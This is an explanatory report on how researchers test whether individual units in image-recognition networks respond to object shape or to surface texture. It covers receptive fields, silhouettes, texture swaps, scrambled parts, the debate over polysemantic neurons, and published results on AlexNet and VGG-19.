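# Testing whether neurons in vision networks respond to object shape or texture, using silhouettes, texture swaps and morphed images

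## How a vision network's neurons are recorded, and why shape and texture are hard to tell apart

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Between the pixels and the scores, it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers call the parts that output these numbers units or, by loose analogy with the brain, neurons, and they have found units that give high values for recognisable things such as dogs, wheels and grass. A unit that gives high values for dogs may respond to their outline, to their fur, or only to the two together. To find out which, a tester makes pictures in which one of these properties changes while the rest stay the same, then compares the unit's values. This matters because a network that recognises dogs by their fur could mistake a shaggy rug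 for a dog and fail to recognise a bronze statue of one.

### From pixels to class scores

Much of the work on this question concerns convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Such a network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called the filter's activation map, and each map is one channel of the layer.

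The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* calculate the size of the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. The input is 227 pixels wide, and the filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so each filter is applied at (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction. With 96 filters, the layer outputs 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers. It needs only 34,848 weights because each filter uses the same weights at every position. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) counts over 1.5 million outputs across the whole network. Only 22,096 of them are distinct, and nearly all the others are copies at different positions.

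This repetition has led to two uses of the word "neuron". Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that some researchers mean a whole channel and others mean a single position in the channel's map. The channel is the natural choice for questions about shape and texture because it performs the same computation everywhere in the image. Here, a unit is one channel, and its activation is a single number for a given image. Since a channel outputs a grid of numbers, the tester has to reduce the grid to one number by taking the largest value, the average, or the value at the centre, which Pospisil and colleagues recorded. This choice can bias a comparison, because the average favours fur that fills the frame over a small dog's head in a corner, while the maximum may be similar for both.

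Most convolutional networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each sum before passing it to the next layer. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a toy example from Feucht and Bau, three neurons receive the same inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which give a sum of about 0.67, and it outputs that sum. The third has large negative weights and a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero, as it would if the sum were −0.01. When a neuron outputs zero for a test image, testers therefore can't tell whether its sum was just below zero or far below it unless they record the sum before the ReLU.

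Later layers repeat the procedure on the previous layer's channels, so their filters combine simple patterns into more complex ones. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The final layers combine the results into one score per class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores fit the labels on a large set of photographs, usually ImageNet. Its standard version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. The labels only name classes and don't specify whether a unit in the middle of the network should respond to an ear, an outline or a coat of fur, so the tester has to discover afterwards what each unit does.

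A vision network's neurons are easy to record. Software can save the activation of every neuron as the network processes an image. The same image produces the same activations every time, whereas a brain neuron's response varies from one showing to the next.

### How much of the picture reaches a unit

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. In AlexNet's first layer, the field is 11 pixels wide, and it grows with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the rule for a simple chain of layers, in which each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it. AlexNet's first layer moves in steps of 4, so the first pooling layer, with windows 3 wide, adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels and brings the field to 19. That pooling layer moves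 in steps of 2, so the next layer, with filters 5 wide, adds 4 × (4 × 2) = 32 pixels and brings the field to 51. By the end of the convolutional layers, the field is 195 pixels wide. In the later networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, it reaches 212 and 483 pixels, and ResNet-50's field is wider than the images the network usually receives.

These numbers limit what a unit can respond to. If a dog is 200 pixels long, a unit with a 51-pixel field can respond to a stretch of its back or a patch of its coat, but never to its whole outline. A unit with a wider field may not use all of it. Pixels near the centre influence the unit more than pixels at the edge because they reach it by more paths. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the region with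 significant influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. A deep unit with the entire dog in its field may therefore still depend on a small patch of fur.

According to Li and colleagues, another design, the vision transformer, has taken over since 2021. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds learned numbers for its position. One extra list, the class token, passes through the network with the patches, and the class scores are computed from its final state. Each block has two steps. In the first, self-attention, every patch can receive information from every other. In the second, a small network processes each patch separately, using the same weights for all. A hidden number in this small network is the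 closest equivalent to a convolutional channel. Two differences from convolutional networks affect testing. Attention spans the whole image from the first block onwards, so even early units could respond to overall form, which a small receptive field would rule out in a convolutional network. The small networks also use a smooth curve, GELU, instead of the ReLU, so slightly negative sums still affect the output.

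### A unit whose strongest photographs all show dogs

The most common way to get a first idea of what a unit in a convolutional network responds to is to run a set of images, such as the ImageNet photographs, through the network and rank them by the unit's activation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) states this formally as a search for the image x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ over a set of images, where φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer and eᵢ picks out unit i. If the top twenty images for a late unit all contained a dog, this would suggest, but not prove, that the unit detects dogs.

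The twenty photographs cannot support that conclusion. Each contains a dog's outline, including its ears and muzzle, along with fur, a familiar pose such as a head turned to the camera, and a typical background such as a lawn or a sofa. A unit that responded only to fur could produce exactly this top twenty, and so could a unit that responded to muzzle-shaped contours. Adding another hundred photographs from the same collection helps little, because the same features occur together in those too.

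The problem appears even with handwritten digits. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the images that most strongly activate one unit are almost all 2s, and the caption describes the unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". A 2 has both, so these images don't show which stroke the unit responds to. In photographs, the background can also affect the response. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a unit in a scene-recognition network that fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them. Someone who marked the active regions would label the unit "grass", and someone who glanced at the whole photographs might label it "animals", but both labels would be wrong.

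Looking at the images that activate a unit least, as well as those that activate it most, narrows down what the unit responds to but doesn't always identify it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reproduces a case in which the images that barely activate a unit make it clear that the unit is not a corn detector, but the pattern shared by its strongest images is still hard to describe.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit very similar to the dog unit. The article is about images that a computer constructs to activate a chosen unit, starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step. For one unit in the middle of the network GoogLeNet, the constructed image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the procedure had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, one had upward curves, and what they shared was mostly fur. One of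 the real photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. The spoon is good evidence that the unit isn't detecting a dog's head, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to the texture of fur, its colour or both. The same article shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a unit may have no single trigger.

### Changing one property at a time

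A constructed image has the advantage that it need not respect the coincidences of the photograph collection. Edited photographs share that advantage and stay closer to ordinary pictures. Take one of the dog unit's twenty photographs, a dog standing side-on on a lawn, and consider four edits. If a single property drives the unit, each candidate predicts its own pattern of high and low activations:

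| Edit to the photograph | Dog outline, any pose | Fur | Side-on standing pose | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the fur with brickwork | high | low | high | high |
| Replace the lawn with plain grey | high | high | high | low |
| Turn the dog to face the camera | high | high | low | high |
| Replace the dog with a furry cushion | low | high | low | high |

No two columns of the table match, so the four edits together can separate explanations that the original photographs could not. They can also reveal a unit that needs both a dog's outline and fur, because its activation would drop for the brickwork and the cushion but stay high for the other two edits. If the activation stays high for all four, either outline or fur may be enough alone, or the unit may respond to something that no edit removed. Real edits can change more than the intended feature. Turning the dog also changes its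 outline, and brickwork adds straight edges that the fur did not have.

The evidence in such a test is the difference between the responses to the original image and its edited version. Brain-imaging researchers use the same comparison. In *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a program edits pictures to remove or replace one concept while preserving the rest, which helps to rule out background, colour and position as explanations. A brain region that responds strongly to the original and almost as strongly to the edited version counts as a false positive. Automated methods for labelling network features also use edited images. The AI agent in *AnyBottle* (2026) receives the images that most strongly activate a feature, along with image-editing tools, and is instructed to check whether a feature that seems to respond to an object is actually responding to a material such as fur, or to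 one part of the object.

### Drawn shapes and single brain neurons

Long before these networks existed, physiologists recording from single neurons in monkeys' brains began using artificial pictures because photographs vary in too many ways at once. Much of this work concerns V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage that receives much of its input from V4. In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) refer to a long tradition of testing inferotemporal neurons with abstract shapes, and they showed such shapes to network units.

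Silhouettes belong to the same tradition. For *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance*, physiologists pictured 24 objects from two viewpoints each and showed every view both in natural form and as a silhouette, upright and upside down. They flashed each picture for a fifth of a second while the monkey kept its gaze on a dot. This design allowed them to compare a neuron's response to a silhouette directly with its response to the same object in full detail.

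Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet with a stimulus set from earlier V4 research, 362 pictures made by rotating 51 simple closed shapes. They presented the pictures in white on black and analysed AlexNet's units as an electrophysiologist would analyse cells, an approach they call "artiphysiology". V4 researchers now also borrow methods from work on artificial networks. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) applies sets of drawn shapes and textures to "digital twins", computer models that predict how individual V4 neurons would respond.

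### Two pictures of what a network learns

Researchers began using these tests on networks while they disagreed about how convolutional networks recognise objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) named the two positions in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Under the shape hypothesis, early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and deeper layers combine the parts into whole objects. This was the textbook account, and visualisations that showed object parts in deep layers seemed to support it. It also made the networks attractive as models of human vision, because shape is the most important cue people use to recognise objects.

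According to the texture hypothesis, a network's answer depends more on surface patterns than on the object's overall shape. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes texture as "shape at a fine scale". The hypothesis is plausible because an animal's coat covers far more pixels than its boundary, and a network's first layers already respond to the short lines and edges that make up a coat. If fur alone identifies the breed, the training labels don't reward the network for also learning the animal's parts and their arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks they tested relied more on texture than on shape.

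Both hypotheses are about the network's final answer, and they may not hold for a single unit. A network that classifies mostly by texture may still contain units that respond to curves or heads, and one that relies on shape will almost certainly have some units that respond to fur.

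## Stating the claim and choosing the unit before making images

Before making any images, the tester has to define shape and texture, pick one claim about the unit, and decide which number to record. A report that a unit "tracks shape" could mean that the unit responds to a dog's whole outline, or that it responds to the curve of an ear wherever one appears. The same set of images could support one of these claims and refute the other.

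### Competing definitions of shape and texture

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, define shape most narrowly, as an object's two-dimensional silhouette, with no information about what kind of object it is. Geirhos and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include both the silhouette, which they treat as only the bounding contour, and the contours inside it that describe the object's three-dimensional form, such as the line where a dog's near leg overlaps the far one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, whether it spans the whole object or only a distinctive part of it.

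Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ImageNet classes, "ipod" and "comic book". Both objects are rectangular, so by the silhouette definition they have much the same shape. By the two broader definitions they differ, because an iPod has a screen and a control wheel, while a comic book has panels and lettering. A unit that fires for iPods but not for comic books could therefore count as a shape unit for Kim and colleagues, but a test that used only silhouettes would not detect its preference.

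Texture also has two working definitions. Geirhos and colleagues call an image region a texture if its statistics are spatially stationary. This means that if you slide a small window across the region and measure a property such as average brightness or the share of vertical edges, the measurements stay about the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues instead require a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes. Honeycomb qualifies because people can still recognise it in small pieces.

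Whether bottles count as a texture can depend on which of these definitions is used. A single bottle is not a texture, because a window over the neck gives different measurements from a window over the base. Geirhos and colleagues do count many bottles side by side as a texture, and used such pictures as texture images for man-made objects, even though each bottle has the same contours as it does alone. Under the other definition, these pictures are a doubtful case because a patch smaller than one bottle contains no repetition.

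The example shows that both definitions of texture need a window size. For a network unit, the natural window is its receptive field. If each bottle is 60 pixels wide, a whole bottle can't fit in a 51-pixel field, but three fit in a 195-pixel field. A unit that detects bottle necks would fire strongly for the wall, and a tester who had labeled that picture "texture" would wrongly record the unit as a texture unit.

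In this report, a silhouette is an object's outline filled with one uniform tone. Local shape means short pieces of contour and small parts, such as an ear or a corner. Overall form is how all the parts and contours are arranged relative to one another. Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are roughly the same across a region. Testing whether a unit responds to local shape therefore requires different images from testing whether it responds to overall form.

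### Five claims about one unit

Even with the terms fixed, a claim about a unit can be stronger or weaker. In 2020, researchers studied curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in the network InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They separated four claims, which they called causality, generality, purity and family. Studying shape and texture requires a fifth claim, that the network uses the unit in its predictions.

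Causality means that the unit responds to the feature itself, not to something that usually appears with it. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve detector show clocks, so a person looking only at photographs might call it a clock detector. The evidence for causality comes from images in which only the contour changes. Images constructed to increase the unit's activation are also evidence, because if they consistently contain curves, then curves must be what increases it.

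A unit's response to one dog silhouette supports causality for that dog, but it is little evidence of generality, the claim that the unit responds to many versions of the feature. Curve detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and brightness, colour and texture have little effect on them. A dog-outline unit would have to respond to large and small dogs, several breeds, and outlines filled with fur, brick or plain grey. The tester has to state the range in advance, because no unit responds at every size and a range chosen afterwards can always be trimmed to fit the results.

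Purity is the claim that the unit responds to only one kind of thing. Edited pictures of dogs cannot support this claim, however careful the edits, because the unit might also respond to cars. Testing for purity requires a broad sample of photographs, which should include some that activate the unit weakly or moderately. A second trigger that never produces the highest activations would be missing from the twenty images that activate the unit most.

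The family claim is about a group of units. Each curve detector responds to a limited range of orientations, but together the group covers all or nearly all of the circle. To support such a claim, the tester records every member across the whole range and looks for gaps. If one unit's activation drops when a dog turns round, other units in the family may respond to the new view, so the layer could still represent the dog at every angle.

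None of this establishes that the network uses the unit's output. A unit may respond reliably to outlines while later layers give its output almost no weight. Evidence of use requires an intervention on the network, such as ablation, in which the tester sets the unit's activation to zero or to its average and checks whether the class scores change.

Saying that a unit "tracks shape" doesn't specify which of these claims hold, and some can be true of a unit while others are not. Suppose dog silhouettes activate a unit, but car bodies do too, and removing the unit changes none of the network's predictions. Causality holds for this unit, purity fails, and there is no evidence that the network uses it.

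### Recording a channel, a position or a direction

If the tester records the largest value in a channel's grid for an original image and an edited one, the two values may come from different parts of the picture. The maximum might sit on the dog's ear in the original and on a fence post after the edit. Recording the value at one fixed position avoids this, and the tester then knows exactly which pixels could have affected the number, but the object has to stay in the right place.

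Either choice still assumes that a single channel is the right thing to test. The alternative is a direction, a weighted sum of many channels. If a₁, a₂, … aₙ are the activations of all the channels at one position, the tester chooses weights v₁, v₂, … vₙ and records

s = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ.

A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The tester can run every image test on s the same way as on a channel.

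Researchers began to prefer directions because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it in arguing that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than units to hold them spreads each feature over several units. A small example shows how this could work. Take four units, and let each feature switch on two of them:

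| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brickwork | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four units now represent six features. Unit 1 looks polysemantic, since it fires for cat faces, car fronts and brickwork. A later unit can still detect cat faces by adding units 1 and 2, because the sum is 2 for a cat face and at most 1 for any other single feature. This can fail when features appear together. A car front and grass together switch on all four units, so the sum is 2 even though there is no cat. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

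If a network does this, unit 1 would respond in shape tests to both a car's front and a patch of brickwork, and a tester might conclude that it combines shape with texture. Testing the sum of units 1 and 2 would give a clearer result.

In a real network nobody knows the right sums beforehand, so researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. The training usually minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions in use. In 2024, Liv Gorton applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that had not been found in single neurons. These filled gaps in the range of orientations. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. This suggests that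 a tester who examined only single channels would have missed some of the network's shape detectors. A direction from an autoencoder still needs the full set of image tests, because the method can produce tidy-looking features even for a network with random weights.

### The 2026 case for single neurons

The main challenge to this view is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Nick Cammarata wrote in October 2026. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped build the case for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a group of connected InceptionV1 neurons in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. In the four-unit example, this would be like finding that nothing ever adds units 1 and 2.

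Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to ordinary design problems. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He puts the figure at 99 to 100% after design changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

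*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports a new explanation of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata contends that it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. A tester could check this with two drawings. A plain V on a grey background should activate the neuron, and a cat's face with the V-shaped contours smoothed away should not. If both predictions held, this famous example of a polysemantic neuron would turn out to be a local-shape unit.

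Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main function and roughly another 7% have two related functions. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Earlier that year, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron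 Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a single language model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its specialised sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that the stronger an activation is, the more precisely they can describe what causes it. Edited images often activate a unit less than the original photographs did, so a weak response to a silhouette may fall in the range where descriptions of the unit are least reliable.

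Critics have objected to the scope of these claims. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can so far explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per word or word fragment fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the work will transfer, but notes that nobody outside the labs can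 tell whether the methods apply to unpublished designs.

A position between the two camps may be the most useful for vision transformers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block of a transformer reads and adds to. Linsefors thinks superposition would cause too much interference in the hidden neurons of the MLPs, the small networks inside each block. If this holds for images as well as text, a tester should record single hidden neurons in the MLPs and look for directions in the residual stream.

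Single channels are a reasonable place to start, and a direction is worth testing when a channel responds to things with no visible connection. But the dispute over polysemanticity doesn't settle whether a neuron responds to shape or texture. A neuron that only adds evidence for "dog" would count as clean by the standards of Cammarata or of Shone and Dunlap, but it could be responding to outlines, to fur or to either one.

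### Predictions written down in advance

Once the tester has chosen a claim and a number to record, the last step is to write down what each explanation predicts. This requires a meaning for "high" and "low". One simple scale is

r = (edited image − grey image) / (original image − grey image),

where each term is the unit's activation. A value near 1 means that the edit made no difference, and a value near 0 means that it removed the response. If the unit gives 0.5 for plain grey, 8.5 for the original dog and 6.5 for its silhouette, then r = 6/8 = 0.75. The tester might decide beforehand to call anything above 0.7 high and anything below 0.3 low, and to treat values in between as undecided.

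The table applies this to four kinds of unit that all respond to a photograph of an upright dog. In the texture swap, brickwork replaces the fur. The scrambled version rearranges pieces of the dog that are large enough to keep an ear or a paw whole. The rotation turns the dog upside down.

| Kind of unit | Silhouette | Texture swap | Scrambled parts | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline unit: responds to the whole outline of an upright dog | high | high | low | low |
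| Local-contour unit: responds to the tip of an upright ear | high | high | high | low |
| Texture unit: responds to fur | low | low | high | high |
| Unit that needs both the upright outline and fur | low | low | low | low |

Scrambling distinguishes the outline unit from the local-contour unit, and the texture unit from the unit that needs both cues. Each unit should respond the same way to the silhouette and the texture swap, but both tests are worth running because they fail in different ways. A silhouette looks unlike anything in the training photographs, so a unit may respond weakly only because the picture is unfamiliar. The texture swap looks more like a photograph, but the brick texture adds its own edges.

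Several entries depend on details that the tester has to specify first. A local-contour unit that responds to an eye would give a low value for the silhouette, which has no eyes. A texture unit that prefers hair lying in one direction could give a low value after a quarter turn. The bottom row needs the most care, because a unit would also show four low values if the edits had damaged the pictures. To rule this out, the tester can use the same editing tools to put the original fur back inside the original outline and check that the activation recovers.

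## Making and using silhouettes and outline drawings

Silhouettes are the quickest test of whether a unit needs texture, but the result depends heavily on how the tester makes them. A careless cut-out, the wrong fill colour or a shift of a few pixels can stop a unit from responding even though it does respond to outlines.

### From photograph to silhouette

The first step is to make a mask, a map that marks each pixel as object or background. Some image collections come with masks. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, took the largest marked object in each picture, painted it white on black, and scaled it to at most 200 pixels on its longer side. Geirhos and colleagues had no masks, so they used a tracing program to turn photographs of objects on white backgrounds into black shapes. They then checked every image by hand, because software can't determine which holes to fill.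 A car wheel should be solid black, but the hole in a doughnut should stay white. The usual mistakes with a dog are filling the gap between its legs and including its shadow on the lawn, both of which change the outline.

The tester should make each silhouette in both black on white and white on black, because swapping the colors reverses every edge. If a first-layer filter gives 3 for a step from dark to light, it gives about −3 for the opposite step, which the ReLU turns into zero. A unit that depends on such filters could respond to a dark dog on a light background and ignore the same dog in white on black. Pospisil and colleagues used only white shapes on black, and they assume that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark objects.

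If the silhouette is on a new background, the unit's response to that background alone also has to be measured as a baseline. Suppose a unit gives 0.5 for plain grey, 2.5 for plain white, 8.5 for the dog photograph and 4.5 for a black dog on white. Measured against grey, the silhouette keeps half of the photograph's response (4/8). But the white background alone gives 2.5, so the silhouette adds only 2, a quarter of what the photograph adds. Placing the silhouette on the same grey as the baseline image avoids the problem.

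To compare a silhouette with its own photograph, the tester should keep the object's original size and position. Comparing silhouettes of different objects requires a rule for scaling them. *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons* (Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels, 2017), a study of monkey neurons that respond to bodies, gave all silhouettes the same area and centred each on its centre of mass. Equal areas make a snake much longer than a turtle, so it may extend beyond the receptive field, while equal lengths, as in *BareBones*, give the snake far fewer pixels.

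Pospisil and colleagues made their largest shape 32 pixels wide, so that every shape fitted inside the receptive fields from the second layer onwards with room to move. They left out the first layer because its 11-pixel fields would have cut the shapes off. In early layers, small shifts can change which shapes a unit responds to most strongly. When they moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left for one second-layer unit, its overall response stayed at 87% of the maximum, but its responses to the individual shapes no longer correlated with those at the centre. Testing this unit at only one position would have led to the wrong conclusion about its shape selectivity.

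### Silhouettes, outlines and plain shaded objects

Outline drawings and computer models rendered in plain matte grey also remove texture, but they keep different things:

| Picture | Outer contour | Inner contours | Shading | Object differs in tone from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled silhouette | yes | no | no | yes |
| Outline drawing | yes, as a thin line | no | no | no |
| Plain grey shaded object | yes | yes | yes | yes |

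An outline drawing of a dog is equally white inside and outside the contour. A unit that responds to a dark region with a curved upper edge may not respond to the drawing, even though the contour is in the right place, because the contour is only a line a few pixels thick with an edge on each side. Edge-detection software produces a different kind of drawing, which also includes strong edges inside the object. Geirhos and colleagues blurred each picture slightly before detecting edges, which removes fine hairs but can leave bold markings such as a zebra's stripes.

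The shaded object is closest to the broader definitions of shape. A unit that responds to a grey model of a dog but not to its silhouette probably relies on inner features such as the eyes or muzzle, and this result is no reason to call it a fur unit.

### Glass figurines, outlines and scrambled silhouettes

The best-known silhouette experiments on networks come from Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet, and looked at the networks' answers, not at single units. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the network's five most probable classes out of 1,000. The results for VGG-19, the better of the two, were:

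| Images | Number shown | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 8 |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 40 | 20 |
| The same silhouettes, white on black | 40 | 7 |
| The same silhouettes, red on white | 40 | 9 |
| Outlines traced from the same silhouettes | 40 | 3 |
| Silhouettes with their parts rearranged | 6 | 5 |
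| Silhouettes with sawtooth edges | 6 | 0 |

AlexNet recognised 15 of the black silhouettes, one outline drawing and none of the figurines. People easily recognised the figurines, outlines and ordinary silhouettes.

Among the retextured objects, such as a camel with zebra stripes, VGG-19 ranked the shape's class in its top five for seven of the 20 man-made objects but only one of the 20 animals. It did no better at identifying the texture's class, which it got right for seven of the 40 objects. It often classified photographs of real glass figurines as glass or metal kitchenware, such as a water jug. For the outline drawings, it ranked "envelope" first or second 14 times, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white.

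VGG-19 named half of the black silhouettes correctly, which it could hardly have done without using shape, but some of its mistakes were bizarre. Its top answer for a porcupine was "bald eagle". It labelled a bear drawn with straightened contours "warplane" or "stretcher", which also have straight edges. Baker and colleagues suspected that the network was recognising short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, and ignoring how they fitted together. This would also explain why it did better on man-made objects, which more often have one distinctive part.

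Researchers altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts while keeping most of the local curves. VGG-19 still named five of the six, and its answers for the shirt included "sweatshirt". Ten students who saw each image for one second named 23% of the scrambled objects. In the other version, they kept the overall form but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. VGG-19 named none of these, while another ten students named 92%. The researchers concluded that the networks use local contour but have no access to overall form.

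The evidence that the network uses local contour is good, although it rests on six images. The claim that overall form plays no part goes further than the data. The probability of the correct class was on average 2.26 times as high for intact silhouettes as for those with rearranged parts. The sawtooth edge also adds a jagged pattern as well as removing the original curves, and VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles. Information about overall form could have been present somewhere in the network but had less effect on the answer than that pattern. Baker and colleagues discuss this possibility as "the latency problem", and class scores alone can't rule it out.

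The sawtooth result also matters for making silhouettes, because a mask enlarged from a low resolution has stair-stepped edges. These edges could keep a unit from responding even if it would respond to a smooth outline.

### AlexNet's units and the 362 shapes

Pospisil and colleagues looked inside the network. They tested whether AlexNet's units respond to the 362 drawn shapes in the way many V4 neurons do, by preferring a particular curve at a particular place on the boundary, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The model they fitted gives the predicted response to shape i as

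Rᵢ = k · maxⱼ [ exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ].

The index j runs over points on the shape's boundary. The curvature c goes from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and the angle a is the point's direction from the centre of the shape. The unit's preferred curvature and angle are μ_c and μ_a, the two σ values set the tolerance around each, and k sets the scale. A point that matches both preferences exactly gives the full response k. A point that matches in angle but is off by one σ_c in curvature gives k × e^(−1/2), or about 0.61k. Because the formula takes the maximum over all points, the response depends only on the best-matching one.

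For each unit, the researchers tested all 65,536 combinations of four preference parameters, with 16 values per parameter, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. For one second-layer unit, which preferred sharp points at the upper left, the correlation was 0.78.

They set no threshold for passing, so they reported distributions rather than a count of the units that passed in each layer. AlexNet's median correlation was somewhat higher than the V4 neurons' median of 0.48 from the second layer to the last, and it rose only modestly with depth. This comparison favors AlexNet because noise in brain recordings lowers the V4 correlations. After a correction for noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any AlexNet layer.

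The layers differed much more clearly in how their units responded to changes in position. The researchers scored each unit on how consistent its shape preferences stayed as the shapes moved, from 0 for no agreement across positions to 1 for perfect agreement. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had median scores close to or above the median for V4 neurons. The unit closest to the ideal on both measures was in the seventh layer, with a correlation of 0.77 and a position score of 0.91.

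Several controls support the result:

- **Shuffled responses.** When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07. With the real responses, 99% were above it, so the model could not fit just anything.
- **An untrained network.** With random weights, only about 14% of units exceeded 0.5, and none reached the top of the trained network's range. The design of the network alone does not produce the tuning.
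- **Size and brightness.** Doubling the size of the shapes or dimming them made little difference to the range of responses.
- **Very selective units.** The researchers excluded units that responded to far fewer shapes than V4 neurons do. Across all layers, 13% of units responded to none of the 362 shapes.

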